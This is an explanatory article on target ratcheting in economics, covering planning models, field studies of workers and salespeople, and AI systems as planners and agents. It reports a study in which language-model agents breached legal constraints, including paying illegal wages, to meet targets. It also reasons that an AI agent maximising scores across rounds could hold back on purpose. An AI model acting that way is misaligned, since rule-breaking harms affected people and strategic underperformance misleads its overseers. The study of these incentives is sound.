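# Target ratcheting: what happens when planners, platforms and AI systems raise targets after good performance

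## What it means to raise a target after good performance

Target ratcheting is the practice of setting the next target higher because somebody beat the last one. Suppose a ministry gives a factory a target of 100 tonnes for the year. The factory produces 110, its managers collect a bonus, and the ministry sets next year's target at 108. If the factory had produced exactly 100, the target would have stayed at 100. The managers now know that beating a target makes the next one harder to meet, and some will decide they should have stopped at 102 tonnes.

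Economists first studied the problem with centrally planned economies in mind. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) called the use of current performance to set future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". The practice is also common in company budgets, sales quotas and fitness apps, some of which now use software to set the target.

The *planner* (usually called the "principal" in economic theory) is whoever sets the target, whether a ministry, a manager, a platform's algorithm or an AI system. The *agent* is whoever must meet it, which may be an enterprise, a worker or an AI system, called an *AI agent* in that role. The *target* is the level of performance that the planner asks for over some period. The *adjustment rate* (often written as λ in economists' models) is the share of any overfulfilment that the planner adds to the next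 target. The factory beat its target by 10 tonnes and the target rose by 8, so the rate is 0.8. At a rate of zero the planner ignores the surplus, and at a rate of one the planner adds all of it to the next target. The rate can also exceed one. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Year-end slacker or year-round performer?* (2018), the accounting professor Michal Matějka gives the example of a manager with a target of 18 who achieves 20 and then receives a target of 21, more than the manager has yet delivered.

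The *ratchet effect* is the loss of effort or openness that follows when agents expect good performance to raise their future targets. Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013), in *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, distinguish this response from the practice of raising targets, though many writers conflate the two. The distinction matters because either can occur without the other. A planner may ratchet targets for years without agents noticing or caring, and an agent may hold back for fear of a planner who never intended to raise anything. Roland and Szafarz (1990) modelled a Soviet-type economy in which a planner could form its plans in two ways and a manager could hold either of two beliefs about them. They found that the strength of the ratchet effect depended heavily on the combination.

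### Why a planner learns from output

The ministry has a sound reason to raise the target, because it does not know how much the factory can make. The managers know the state of the machines and the slack in last year's plan, while the ministry sees only how many tonnes the factory produced. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, start from this difference in information. Output of 110 is strong evidence that the factory can make 110 in a year like the last one. If the ministry set the target at 100 again, it would plan for less steel than it is likely to get and pay a bonus for ordinary work. Matějka's colleague Pablo Casas-Arce says it is natural to infer from good results that they came fairly easily, and that the target should therefore be harder.

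The ministry could avoid ratcheting by giving every factory the same target, but that target would be out of reach for some factories and trivial for others. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in English public health care, adds that units already above a common target have an incentive to let their performance fall to it. Basing each unit's target on its own past performance corrects these problems but strengthens the ratchet effect.

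A planner may raise the target to 108 rather than 110 because part of a good year is usually luck. Aranda and colleagues describe the adjustment rate as reflecting how much of a gain the planner expects to last. If eight of the extra tonnes came from a better furnace and two from a mild winter, 108 is the right forecast. Roland and Szafarz likewise note that one can read a plan as the planner's expectation of what the enterprise can do. A planner may also choose a low rate so that agents keep the benefit of an improvement for a few years before the target catches up.

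This reasoning leaves out that managers partly choose the factory's output and can see what the ministry will do with it. The planner could try to reassure them with *commitment*, a binding promise not to use what it learns against them later. Freixas and colleagues thought that planners mostly make no such promise in practice.

### What target ratcheting is not

One test for ratcheting is whether the next target would have been lower if the agent had done worse. The factory's target would have been lower, so the factory's own success raised it. Several things that people group with ratcheting fail this test.

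A target can be high without having been raised in response to good performance. If the ministry demands 130 tonnes in the first year from a factory that can make 115, the managers may cheat or give up, but they have no reason to hide capacity to keep later targets low. AI agents also sometimes break rules when no target has been raised. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight language models one-off economic decisions, such as setting wages or sizing trades. When the models had only a performance objective and nobody asked for a violation, between 10.1 and 29.5 per cent of their actions breached a constraint, depending on the model. Misconduct under a target is therefore not in itself a sign of ratcheting.

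*Scheduled escalation* is a target that rises by a fixed timetable, whatever the agent does. If a ministry announces targets of 100, 108 and 116 for the next three years, a factory manager gains nothing by holding back, because output will not affect the plan. Ling and colleagues also ran their agents for 30 periods with targets that tightened every ten. In the wage-setting task, the final step put the labour-cost benchmark at 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320, and five of the eight models went on to pay an illegal wage. The experiment is good evidence of what AI agents do when meeting a target would require breaking the rules. It doesn't show whether they would hide their ability to keep a target from rising, because an agent that had done worse in the early periods would have faced the same benchmark at the same time.

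Real targets often mix the two. Aranda and colleagues, who studied the branches of a travel retailer, separate the part of a target increase that responds to a branch's own results from the part that doesn't, which often reflects company-wide growth. In the factory example, the ministry might have raised every factory's target by three tonnes and added another five to this factory's target because of its surplus. The adjustment rate would then be 0.5, but nobody could work that out from the factory's two targets alone.

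Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. It concerns the measure rather than the level of the target. Bevan and Hood give an example that a voter put to Tony Blair in the 2005 election campaign. English family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, so many local health trusts refused to book appointments any further ahead. This gaming required no increase in the target. The factory's managers, by contrast, can hold back even when the measure is flawless, because they can report their output of good steel accurately and still produce less than they could. The two ideas overlap in one respect, since output was a fair guide to capacity until the ministry began to set targets by it.

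"Ratchet effect" also has a separate meaning in public finance, which goes back to Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman's 1961 work on British government spending. There it means that spending jumps in a war or a crisis and doesn't fall back to its old level afterwards. This usage is about irreversibility and involves no agent who beats a target and no hidden capacity.

### What an agent can do about it

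The simplest response is to keep working as before. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) looked for the ratchet effect among senior managers in nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Targets rose after good performance, but the evidence went against a ratchet effect, which they tested by examining whether past success made the new targets seem harder to the managers. A higher target isn't necessarily harder to meet, since a factory may, for example, have bought a second furnace before its target rose to 108.

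*Holding back* means producing or revealing less than one could, to keep future targets low. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, quote a worker from a 1931 study of American workplaces whose only protection against rising demands was "never to work at anything like full capacity". They also quote a salesperson at a Chilean drinks company who said "I just meet the goals" in a 2017 union document. Soviet directors had a similar rule of thumb that a wise manager exceeded the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. Holding back is hard to detect because a factory that chooses to stop at 102 per cent of its plan has the same output as one that can produce no more.

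*Rule-breaking* means meeting a target by false reports, unsafe shortcuts or breaches of law or instructions. It is most tempting when the target exceeds the *lawful limit*, the best performance the agent can reach without breaking rules. If the factory's lawful limit is 115 tonnes and the target reaches 120, its managers can miss the target, invent five tonnes or run the furnace beyond its safe temperature. Holding back and rule-breaking are partial substitutes. Managers who hold back early may never face a target of 120 tonnes, whereas those who do their best every year, unaware of how the ministry sets its plans, will face it soonest.

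The agent may also quit. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in an experimental labour market without competition, and almost none once they introduced it. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) argues from theory that the problem is worst where the firm has some power over wages and the worker cannot credibly threaten to leave. The chance of leaving also effectively raises the agent's *discount rate*, r, which is how much less the agent values a reward one period later. A manager who will have moved to another ministry by spring can produce 115 now and leave the new target to a successor.

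### Three awkward cases

An app might raise a walker's step goal after a good week, with no money or job at stake. Devices often set such goals automatically already. Garmin's *Auto Goal* (2025) describes a device that bases the daily step goal on the wearer's previous activity. If more walking produces a higher goal, this is target ratcheting. A ratchet effect is less likely, because a person who loses nothing by missing the goal has little reason to keep it low.

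*Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) compared personalized goals with a constant goal of 10,000 steps a day among 64 university staff. An algorithm recalculated the personalized goals every week from each participant's record. Over ten weeks, average daily steps fell by 390 in the group with personalized goals and by 1,350 in the group with the fixed goal. Participants received the same $50 gift certificate for completing the study however far they walked. The trial did not test whether people held back to avoid higher goals, and the algorithm could lower a goal as well as raise it, so the result shows only that basing goals on past behaviour can work better than giving everyone the same goal.

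Once a small payment depends on meeting a goal, people have some incentive to hold back. *Commercial app use linked with sustained physical activity in two Canadian provinces* (Mitchell, Lau and colleagues, 2020) is a year-long study of Carrot Rewards, a Canadian app that paid users four cents for each day they met their goal. For a time, it also paid a 40-cent bonus to users who met the goal on ten days out of fourteen, and then gave them a higher one. Users who fell short kept the old goal. Someone who stopped at nine days could therefore keep the goal from rising, but would lose the bonus. It is hard to imagine many people doing this for cents.

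A sales quota that also falls after bad years can still count as a ratchet. Matějka's comparison of targets to a ratchet wheel, which never turns back, would exclude it on a strict reading, but Aranda and colleagues allow targets to move both ways. Their looser reading is better here, because salespeople can have a reason to hold back even when targets can fall. At the Chilean drinks company, a formula sets each monthly goal at 25 per cent of last month's sales, 15 and 10 per cent of the sales in the two months before that, and 50 per cent of the sales in the same month a year earlier. A hundred extra cases sold in March therefore add 25 to April's goal, 15 to May's, 10 to June's and 50 to the following March's, which adds up to the full hundred within a year. A poor March lowers the same goals in the same way, so one lucky month does not raise a salesperson's goals permanently, but a deliberately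 slow month makes later goals easier to meet. A *pooled target*, which the planner computes from the output of many agents, would weaken the link between a salesperson's own sales and later goals, because each salesperson would have little influence on the target.

Whether targets fall after a miss can depend on the manager's past performance. Wim Van der Stede reports in LSE Accounting's *Target Ratcheting* that, in a survey of 666 entities, firms commonly lowered earnings targets when managers with a good record missed them. For weaker performers, targets rose after success and rarely fell after failure.

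The last case comes from AI research, where researchers replace a benchmark with a harder one once models have solved it. As in ratcheting, good performance raises the target, but usually no agent has a reason to keep the old benchmark in place. The model that solved it may never be tested on the next one, and a developer that held its model back would lose the credit while a competitor solved the benchmark anyway. In that respect the benchmark resembles a pooled target. This changes if the score has consequences for the tested system and the system can take them into account.

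### When the planner is an AI system

The planner in these definitions need not be human. Freixas and colleagues expected some form of ratchet effect in any long relationship where one side delegates to another and learns about it over time. An AI system that sets targets from observed output fits that description, and it can revise them every week, as the step-goal algorithm did, whereas a ministry revised them once a year. Those working to its targets may be people, who share information and can leave, or AI agents, which usually cannot leave and may not remember earlier targets. Should we expect either group to keep working as before, hold back, break rules or quit?

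## Why people hold back when targets follow output

Whether an agent holds back depends on how much of today's bonus a higher target will take away later. Weitzman noted this problem in *The new Soviet incentive model* in 1976, but left it out of his mathematics because it was "very messy". He assumed instead that the enterprise cared only about the present period. In 1980 he worked the problem out in a model simple enough to follow by hand.

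### What one more tonne is worth

In the model that Weitzman published in 1980, the managers of a factory receive a bonus of b for every tonne above the target and lose b for every tonne below it. The planner then sets the next target by a fixed rule:

next target = old target + λ × (output − old target) + fixed increment

The fixed increment is the amount the planner adds to the target each year regardless of output. The managers know the rule and weigh the bonus against the effort of producing more. They discount the future at the rate r, so a rouble next year is worth 1/(1 + r) roubles now. The model also includes luck, which doesn't affect the steps below.

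Suppose λ is 0.5, and the managers produce one tonne more than planned this year but stick to their plans in every later year. They gain b now. Next year's target is half a tonne higher than it would have been, which costs them b/2. Because they don't raise their output to match, the planner then takes back half of the increase, so the target is a quarter of a tonne higher the year after, then an eighth, and so on. These increases add up to one tonne, so the managers eventually pay back the whole bonus and benefit only from having received it earlier.

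For other values of λ up to one, the increases are λ in the first year, λ(1 − λ) in the second, λ(1 − λ)² in the third, and so on. After discounting, the first is worth λ/(1 + r), and each of the others is (1 − λ)/(1 + r) times the one before. A series of this kind adds up to its first term divided by one minus the ratio, which comes to λ/(r + λ). Taking this from the bonus gives the value of an extra tonne today:

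b × [1 − λ/(r + λ)] = b × r/(r + λ)

With r at 0.10 a year and λ at 0.5, the fraction is 0.10/0.60, which leaves one sixth of the incentive. If the bonus is 60 roubles a tonne, managers will stop raising output once the trouble of producing another tonne outweighs 10 roubles, instead of 60. How much steel the ministry loses depends on how quickly that trouble grows with output. It will lose very little from a factory that is close to its physical limit at either figure.

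Neither the fixed increment nor the level of the target appears in the result, but the increment does affect where the target ends up. If output stays constant, the target settles above it by the increment divided by λ. With an increment of three tonnes and λ at 0.5, the managers end up missing the target by six tonnes every year. With no increment, the target settles at whatever the factory produces and the bonus disappears. Holding back therefore doesn't preserve the bonus for ever, but it spares the managers effort that would have earned them almost nothing.

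### How fast the target catches up

The same formula applies to a planner who updates targets every week, if λ and r are both weekly figures. A discount rate of 10 per cent a year, spread evenly over 52 weeks, is about 0.19 per cent a week.

| Updating | λ per update | r per update | Share of b left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.5 | 0.10 | 17% |
| Yearly | 0.1 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Weekly | 0.1 | 0.0019 | 1.9% |
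| Weekly | 0.002 | 0.0019 | about 50% |

An adjustment rate of 0.1 leaves half of the incentive when the planner applies it once a year and almost none when the planner applies it every week. The weekly planner absorbs half of any lasting improvement in about seven weeks, so the agent has only a few weeks to profit from it. Frequent updating does no harm if the rate is small enough. A weekly λ of 0.002 closes about 10 per cent of the gap over a year, much like the yearly planner in the second row, and leaves about the same incentive. The incentive depends on how far the target moves in a year compared with how much the agent discounts a year. Somebody who automates a yearly system so that it updates weekly, but keeps the old adjustment rate, would therefore destroy nearly all of the incentive.

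Delaying target increases also helps the agent. The Soviet reform that Weitzman described in 1976 was supposed to fix the bonus terms for a whole five-year plan, and he expected the longer lag to make the problem "considerably less acute". If every increase in the first row came four years later than under yearly updating, about 43 per cent of the incentive would remain instead of 17. This assumes that managers trust the planners not to step in early, but Weitzman noted that the authorities had sometimes tinkered with incentive schemes.

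The effect also depends on how long each increase lasts. For the Chilean drinks company, Bojilov and colleagues simplify the model so that higher sales this month raise only next month's goal. A salesperson then keeps 1 − λ/(1 + r) of the commission. Before August 2016, supervisors in part of the company set goals as they saw fit, and their adjustment rate, λ, averaged 0.62. At that rate and a yearly discount rate of 10 per cent, the salesperson keeps a little under 40 per cent of the commission in the simplified version, but would keep just over 1 per cent under the full 1980 rule, in which each month's goal builds on the one before. A planner who calculates each target afresh from last month's output and some outside figure therefore weakens incentives much less than one who adds to the old target.

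The company's sales records offer a rough check on the shape of the 1980 formula. As λ rises from zero, r/(r + λ) falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so the first bit of ratcheting should do the most harm. Bojilov and colleagues used the company's switch from supervisors' judgement to a uniform formula to compare salespeople whose supervisors had raised goals a lot with those whose supervisors had raised them little. They found that introducing some ratcheting reduced sales by twice as much as increasing it from an average to a high level. This is the direction the 1980 formula predicts, but the formula implies a larger difference. With monthly goals, an adjustment rate of just 0.11, near the bottom of the supervisors' range, would remove over 90 per cent of the incentive, leaving little for higher rates to remove. Either the increases at this company faded faster than the model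 assumes or the salespeople did not look very far ahead.

### The effect of leaving

If an agent has a 2 per cent chance each week of leaving and so escaping the higher target, the effective weekly discount rate rises from 0.19 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. With weekly updates at λ = 0.1, the share of the incentive that remains rises from 1.9 per cent to about 18 per cent. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured, and they assume that the agent's next employer doesn't know or use the old target.

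A 2 per cent weekly chance of leaving is high, since about two thirds of a workforce would be gone within a year, but some workplaces exceed it. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) studied new recruits at a warehouse that fulfils online orders. In one three-week period, the recruits worked only 91.3 per cent as many hours as in the previous three weeks, partly because some of them had left. For a worker deciding how fast to work, this is equivalent to a discount rate of about 3 per cent a week. At the Chilean company, fewer than one permanent salesperson in a thousand left in a given month, so the chance of leaving does almost nothing there to preserve the incentive to work hard.

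High turnover gives people less reason to hold back, because they leave before the targets they have raised can hurt them. But it is expensive, since the firm has to keep training replacements. Workers who intend to stay still have the same reason to hold back, and they often know the most about how to do the job faster.

### Sharing one target among many agents

The formula also shows how much protection a pooled target gives. Suppose the planner sets one target for N factories and updates it from their average output. An extra tonne from one factory raises the average by 1/N of a tonne, so every later increase in the target is 1/N as large as before. The extra tonne is then worth

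b × [1 − (1/N) × λ/(r + λ)]

With 100 factories, r = 0.10 and λ = 0.5, more than 99 per cent of the incentive remains, compared with 17 per cent when each factory has its own target. Faster updating hardly changes this share, because the loss can never exceed 1/N.

The target still tightens under pooling. If all 100 factories produce ten tonnes more, the average rises by ten and the next target by five, just as it would for a single factory with its own target. Each factory's managers work hard because their own output barely affects the target, but together they raise it to a level none of them wanted. The managers as a group therefore have as much reason to hold back as before, even though pooling removes each factory's own reason to do so. If they could all agree to produce less, they would be back to r/(r + λ). Laboratory experiments by Cardella and Depew (2018), cited by Bojilov and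 colleagues, fit this account. People whose output counted individually held back on their own, while those whose output counted collectively did so only when they could talk to each other.

For ten months, a warehouse studied by Abeler and colleagues set the next month's target speed in each area from the average speed of a randomly chosen group of workers, and applied that target to everyone. The chosen workers slowed down by about 1 per cent relative to the others, a difference that was only marginally significant. That is roughly what pooling should produce. But 154 of the workers also took part in a later online experiment, and those who recognised the incentive to hold back online had slowed down in the warehouse by a further 6 to 7 per cent. That is far more than expected if each worker had little influence on the average. Pooling did not stop these workers from holding back, perhaps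 because they overestimated their influence, worked in areas with few colleagues or coordinated with each other.

### When the assumptions fail

The 1980 model assumes that the bonus is linear, that agents look ahead, that they know how the planner updates targets, and that the planner follows the rule mechanically. Real workplaces depart from each of these assumptions, and the departures don't always make people hold back less.

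Many bonus schemes pay nothing below the target. In *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect*, Hwang (2018) models a two-period contract that pays only for performance above it. Extra output in the first period earns money only if the agent beats that period's target, and a higher target in the second period costs the agent money only if they would have beaten the lower one. If the chance of success is the same in both periods, the gain and the loss shrink together, and the agent holds back by a similar proportion. An agent who expects to miss the second target whatever happens loses nothing if it rises, and may as well produce all they can in the first period. Abeler and colleagues calculate that a firm whose workers fully understood the ratchet might do best to set targets so high that nobody ever earned a bonus, because the workers would then gain nothing by working slowly.

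A cap on commission, by contrast, strengthens the incentive to hold back. At the Chilean company, commission starts at about 75 per cent of the goal and stops growing at 125 per cent. A salesperson who has reached the cap earns nothing from selling another case of beer, but the sale still raises later goals. Bojilov and colleagues found that, compared with when a salesperson was below 80 per cent of the monthly goal, daily sales were 18 per cent lower once the salesperson had passed the goal and 27 per cent lower beyond 120 per cent of it. They take this as evidence of holding back, although a commission that flattens out towards a cap would cause some of the same slowdown without any ratcheting. Sales had already begun to slow at 80 to 90 per cent of the goal, where the cap is a less likely explanation. A penalty for falling below a threshold, such as dismissal, may instead encourage rule-breaking,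 because honestly missing the target may leave an employee worse off than breaking the rules.

The best test of whether workers look ahead is the warehouse's other experiment. Abeler and colleagues randomly divided 1,294 new recruits into two groups. Both groups worked to fixed target speeds in their fourth to sixth weeks. The treatment group knew their target for the next three weeks would be halfway between their own speed and the warehouse average, while the control group knew their target would not depend on their speed. After those three weeks, the treatment group's targets went back to the warehouse average.

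An extra unit of speed therefore raised the next target by half a unit, for one period only. After allowing for the hours that workers would no longer be there, the higher target cancelled a little under half of the value of the extra speed to them. Introducing the bonus had raised output by about 10 per cent among comparable workers, so losing nearly half of it should have reduced output by about 5 per cent. The paper's more careful estimate for workers who understood the scheme was a reduction of at least 5.5 per cent. Output actually fell by 0.1 per cent, and the data rule out a fall much larger than 1 per cent. Among recruits who stayed long enough to face the new target for its full three weeks, the fall was still only 0.5 per cent.

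Fear of dismissal does not seem to explain this, because the firm did not dismiss people for being slow and Abeler and colleagues found no link between speed and dismissal. A further experiment suggests that workers found the scheme hard to work out. The researchers paid 430 of the warehouse's workers to click a button in several short rounds. In one version, the target for the second round was the average of a random number and the worker's clicks in the first round. In a simpler version, the target stayed the same but the experimenters subtracted the first round's earnings from the second's. Both versions gave workers a reason to click less in the first round. With the complicated version, workers averaged 440 clicks when they should have made at most 397. With the simple one, they averaged 337, close to the theory's prediction of 347.

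The simple version also tests the 1980 result. Every coin a worker earned in the first round disappeared in the second, and no time passed in between, so the formula gives an incentive of zero. Workers who understood the ratchet worked about as hard as those who received no piece rate, who clicked about 350 times.

When asked afterwards for the best strategy, 44 per cent of those with the simple version mentioned a reason to go slower at first, compared with 19 per cent of those with the complicated one. Workers who did well on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to notice this incentive. In further experiments with online workers, three features of the complicated version each helped to hide it: the random number, the description in terms of target speeds rather than money, and the way clicking quickly reduced the pay for each later click rather than taking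 away a fixed sum. The warehouse would not allow a test of a simpler scheme there because it feared that output would suffer. In the published version of their paper (2025), Abeler and colleagues conclude that the workers put in more effort than fully rational workers would have, which made the scheme more efficient.

**Knowing the rule.** The recruits had received a full explanation of how their targets would change, so an accurate description of the rule is neither enough to make people hold back nor, as evidence from the Chilean company suggests, necessary. Before the company adopted its formula, salespeople had no written rule for how much their supervisor would raise a goal after a good month. Yet Bojilov and colleagues describe a 2013 field experiment by Brahm and Poblete at the same company in which salespeople behaved as though they knew. The researchers made the goal easier for one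 product category and harder for another. Salespeople whose supervisors did not ratchet sold more of the product with the easier goal, while those whose supervisors ratcheted strongly sold less of it.

The two workplaces differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. The salespeople had worked for the company for years and expected to stay, while the recruits were in their second month. Education doesn't seem to explain the response at the Chilean company, where less educated salespeople responded as strongly as the others. Experience with a particular planner probably matters more than instructions or schooling, though most workers in the warehouse's pooled trial learned very little from ten months of monthly feedback. When agents don't know λ, the formula uses the λ they expect.

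The 1980 model treats λ, the weight the planner gives to a year's output, as fixed. Hwang derives it from what the planner knows. A planner who has estimated the factory's capacity and then sees a year's output should give that output a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the planner's uncertainty about capacity and σ is how much luck moves output from year to year. If both are 10 tonnes, the weight is 0.5. If σ rises to 30 tonnes and τ stays at 10, the weight falls to 0.1. A noisy measure of performance therefore protects the factory, because a sensible planner raises the target less after a good year. The target rises most when the planner knows little about the factory's capacity.

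As the planner learns, the weight on each new year falls, from a half to a third to a quarter if capacity stays constant. This makes the problem worse for managers in their first year, because the planner is now averaging over all years and the first year never drops out. An extra tonne in that year raises the second target by half a tonne, the third by a third of a tonne, the fourth by a quarter, and so on. With a linear bonus and a discount rate of 10 per cent, these increases cost the managers about 1.6 times the bonus they earned for the tonne, so they would lose money by producing it even if it took no effort. Managers therefore have the strongest reason to hide capacity at the start of the relationship, when the planner has the most to learn.

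Planners may also be gentler than a measured λ suggests. In *The Ratchet Effect*, a survey study by Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, the raised targets felt easier to meet, especially where successful managers had more private information and where long-term promises were more credible. Planners who reason strategically, like the one Freixas and colleagues model, may instead be harsher than a mechanical rule and exploit whatever they learn.

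A planner could drop the target and pay a fixed rate for every tonne, which would restore the full incentive to produce. Weitzman considered this in 1976 and thought it would work only where nobody needed a plan. A ministry that has promised steel to a tractor factory needs to know roughly how much steel to expect, and unexpected extra tonnes are of little use.

### Agents with no stake in the next target

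As r grows, r/(r + λ) approaches one. An AI agent is at that extreme if it carries out one task, keeps no record of it and gains nothing from how later tasks turn out. It has no reason to hold back, however much the planner raises the target for the next run.

An AI agent has a reason to hold back only if it gains from later scores. Remembering past targets is not enough, and it may not be necessary, because the agent may find the updating rule in its instructions. An agent that learns the rule this way, and whose objective is the total score over thirty rounds, has as much reason to hold back in the first round as a factory manager has. It may also be better than the warehouse recruits at working this out, since the calculation that most of them missed takes only a few lines of algebra.

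## Hidden ability and planners who cannot commit

The planner in Weitzman's 1980 model follows its rule without considering why the factory did well. A more sophisticated planner would use the year's output to infer how capable the factory is, then set terms to match. The managers would anticipate this when choosing how much to produce. Able managers would then have more to lose than part of each bonus, because a planner who knows exactly what they can do has no need to pay them more than the work costs.

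### Who knows what, and who moves first

Freixas and colleagues, whose 1983 working paper became a journal article in 1985, set this problem out as a game over two periods. A firm has either high or low productivity, which stays the same throughout. The firm knows which, while the planner knows only the odds and can observe output but not effort. The order of moves is:

1. The planner offers a pay scheme for the first period, made up of a lump sum and a bonus per unit.
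2. The firm chooses how much to produce and collects its pay.
3. The planner revises its estimate of the firm's productivity in the light of that output and offers a new scheme.
4. The firm chooses its output again.

At the first step the planner makes no promise about the third. It also wants to pay no more than it must, because raising the money has a social cost. If the planner knows whether a firm is weak or able, it therefore pays the firm just enough to cover its costs, which are lower for an able firm. An able firm makes a profit in the second period only if the planner is unsure whether it is able or mistakes it for a weak one.

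### A worked example

Suppose each unit costs an able agent 1 to produce and a weak agent 2. The planner lets the agent choose between making one unit and being paid 2, or making two units and being paid P. A second unit is worth 1.5 to the planner, so it is worth producing only if the agent is able. The agent weights the future by δ relative to the present.

| | Produces one unit | Produces two units |
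|---|---|---|
| Able agent | earns 1 now and 1 later, worth 1 + δ | earns P − 2 now and nothing later |
| Weak agent | earns nothing now or later | earns P − 4 now, then quits |

An able agent who produces one unit looks weak, so the planner offers 2 for one unit again. If the agent produces two, the planner learns that it is able and will later pay only 2 for two units, which is what they cost. The able agent therefore reveals itself only if P − 2 is at least 1 + δ, so P must be at least 3 + δ, whereas 3 would be enough if there were no later period.

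But a weak agent can take the same offer. Two units cost it 4, so at a pay of 3 + δ it gains δ − 1 by pretending to be able. If δ is greater than 1, it will take the large payment and quit before the planner asks for two units at a pay of 2. Any payment that attracts the able agent then also attracts the weak one, and the planner cannot tell them apart.

The weight δ can be above 1 because it covers everything after the first period. If the relationship goes on indefinitely, δ is 1/r, or 10 at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. Turnover doesn't help much, since δ is still about 45 with weekly targets and a 2 per cent chance of leaving each week. The same chance of leaving restored some of the incentive in Weitzman's model.

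The planner could set a harder test by asking for n units instead of two. The able agent would then want a payment of n + 1 + δ, and pretending to be able would cost the weak agent 2n, so the test works once n reaches 1 + δ. If δ is 10, an able agent would have to produce eleven units in the first year to prove itself, and few agents can produce eleven times the usual amount.

The weak agent gains from pretending only because it can quit. If it had to stay and produce two units for a payment of 2 in the second period, it would lose more than it had gained.

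### When an able firm gives itself away

In the model by Freixas and colleagues, the firm can choose any level of output, but an able firm does one of two things in the first period. It either produces what suits it best that year, which reveals its ability, or produces exactly what a weak firm would. Imitating a weak firm means giving up some bonus now for a profit later. The able firm always reveals itself if this sacrifice is large enough and always imitates if it is small enough. In between, it reveals itself some of the time. The more often able firms reveal themselves, the more likely it is that a firm with low output really is weak. The planner then offers low-output firms a higher bonus, which makes imitation more rewarding for an able firm.

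The planner can make imitation more expensive by raising the first-period bonus, since a firm that holds back then gives up more. Where the cost of imitation rises with the bonus, Freixas and colleagues prove that the best first-period bonus is at least as high as it would be in a one-period relationship. But getting firms to fully reveal their productivity can be very expensive. In their example with quadratic costs, the bonus must be √(δ × H/(H − L)) times what a unit is worth to the planner, where H is the productivity of able firms and L that of weak ones. With δ at 1, this is 1.4 times the unit's worth if able firms are twice as productive as weak ones, and 3.3 times if they are only 10 per cent more productive. The planner would also gain little from telling such similar firms apart.

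The planner can also set terms so demanding that a weak firm produces nothing in the first period. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be the planner's best choice even if it would want both weak and able firms to produce in a one-period relationship. Weak firms can therefore be left idle because the planner cannot convince able firms that it won't raise their targets later.

### Many levels of ability

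*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator who hires a firm for one project in each of two periods and reimburses its costs. The firm's efficiency can lie anywhere within a range, as it can for real agents, and its managers can cut costs further by working harder. The regulator sees only the final cost. Efficiency stays the same in both periods, and luck doesn't affect costs. The regulator can commit to only one period at a time, and the firm may quit after the first.

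Under these conditions, Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period pay scheme can lead every type of firm to reveal its underlying costs. Suppose a firm that could do the project for 100 before any effort to cut costs poses as one that would need 101. This barely reduces its first-period profit, because a small change from the most profitable level of effort makes almost no difference. In the second period, the regulator overestimates the firm's costs by 1, and the firm keeps the difference. To prevent this, the regulator must pay extra for the better result in the first period, but then the firm at 101 will produce that result once, take the money and quit. The same problem, shown earlier in the worked example, arises at every cost level in the range.

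The regulator can still sort firms into broad classes. If the disutility of effort is quadratic, the cost targets for any two classes must differ by a minimum amount, which grows with the weight of the future. Laffont and Tirole show that when firms differ only slightly, the regulator can hardly improve on a single cost target for everyone, unless it uses an intricate scheme in which the cost level firms choose alternates endlessly between two values as one moves from less to more efficient firms.

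Under a single cost target, able firms need little effort to meet it and weak firms need a lot. The weakest work harder than they would if the regulator had full information. With quadratic effort costs and uniformly distributed abilities, average effort in the first period is the same as it would be if the regulator could commit. In this case the ratchet effect shifts effort from more able firms to less able ones, so anyone who measured only average effort would miss it.

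### What a promise would change

Suppose the planner in the worked example could commit to offering the same choice in both periods, one unit for 2 or two units for 3. An able agent earns 1 per period from either option, so paying slightly more than 3 is enough to make it produce two units each time. A weak agent would lose 1 by producing two units, so it never pretends to be able. This works for any value of δ. The able agent still earns 1 + δ in total, as it would with a single payment of 3 + δ, but the planner now spreads the payment over both periods, so a weak agent cannot profit by taking the first payment and leaving. Laffont and Tirole report that, in general, a regulator able to commit would offer the same scheme twice and ignore what it had learned.

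By the second period, though, the planner knows which agents are able. Each would produce the same two units for 2 instead of 3, so breaking the promise saves 1 per able agent without reducing output. If the able agents foresee this, they will not reveal their ability.

A planner never loses by being able to commit, since it could always promise to do what it would have done anyway. Yet planners rarely commit, and Freixas and colleagues suggest three reasons: the next planner may not feel bound by the promise, long-term plans for many enterprises are expensive to draw up, and a planner who expects to learn more would have to write a clause for everything it might learn. Laffont and Tirole add that nobody can describe future tasks in advance, so whoever assigns them keeps some discretion. Freixas and colleagues mention the fast typist who soon ends up with too much to type. The extra typing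 breaks no agreement, because none covered the amount of work.

### Relationships without an end

A two-period model overstates how much a planner can learn, because an able agent has no later targets to protect in the last period, so the planner can always learn the truth then. Gerardi and Maestri (2020) removed the last period in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*. In their model, a worker privately knows whether their costs are high or low, the firm offers contracts for one period at a time, and a worker who turns down every contract leaves for good. Each worker's output per period has an upper limit.

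The firm can fully separate the two types and keep both only if the weight of the future, multiplied by the output it would want from a weak worker, is no more than that ceiling. With yearly contracts and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that output could be no more than a tenth of the maximum. As both sides become very patient, the firm can only offer everyone the same contract for ever and learn nothing, or offer such low pay that the weak workers leave at once.

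Which of these happens depends on the share of agents who are able. If the first unit in the worked example is worth 4 to the planner, the planner can make 2 per period from every agent by asking each for one unit. It can instead pay 2 for two units and make 3.5 per period from each able agent and nothing from the weak ones. The second policy is better if more than four sevenths of the agents are able.

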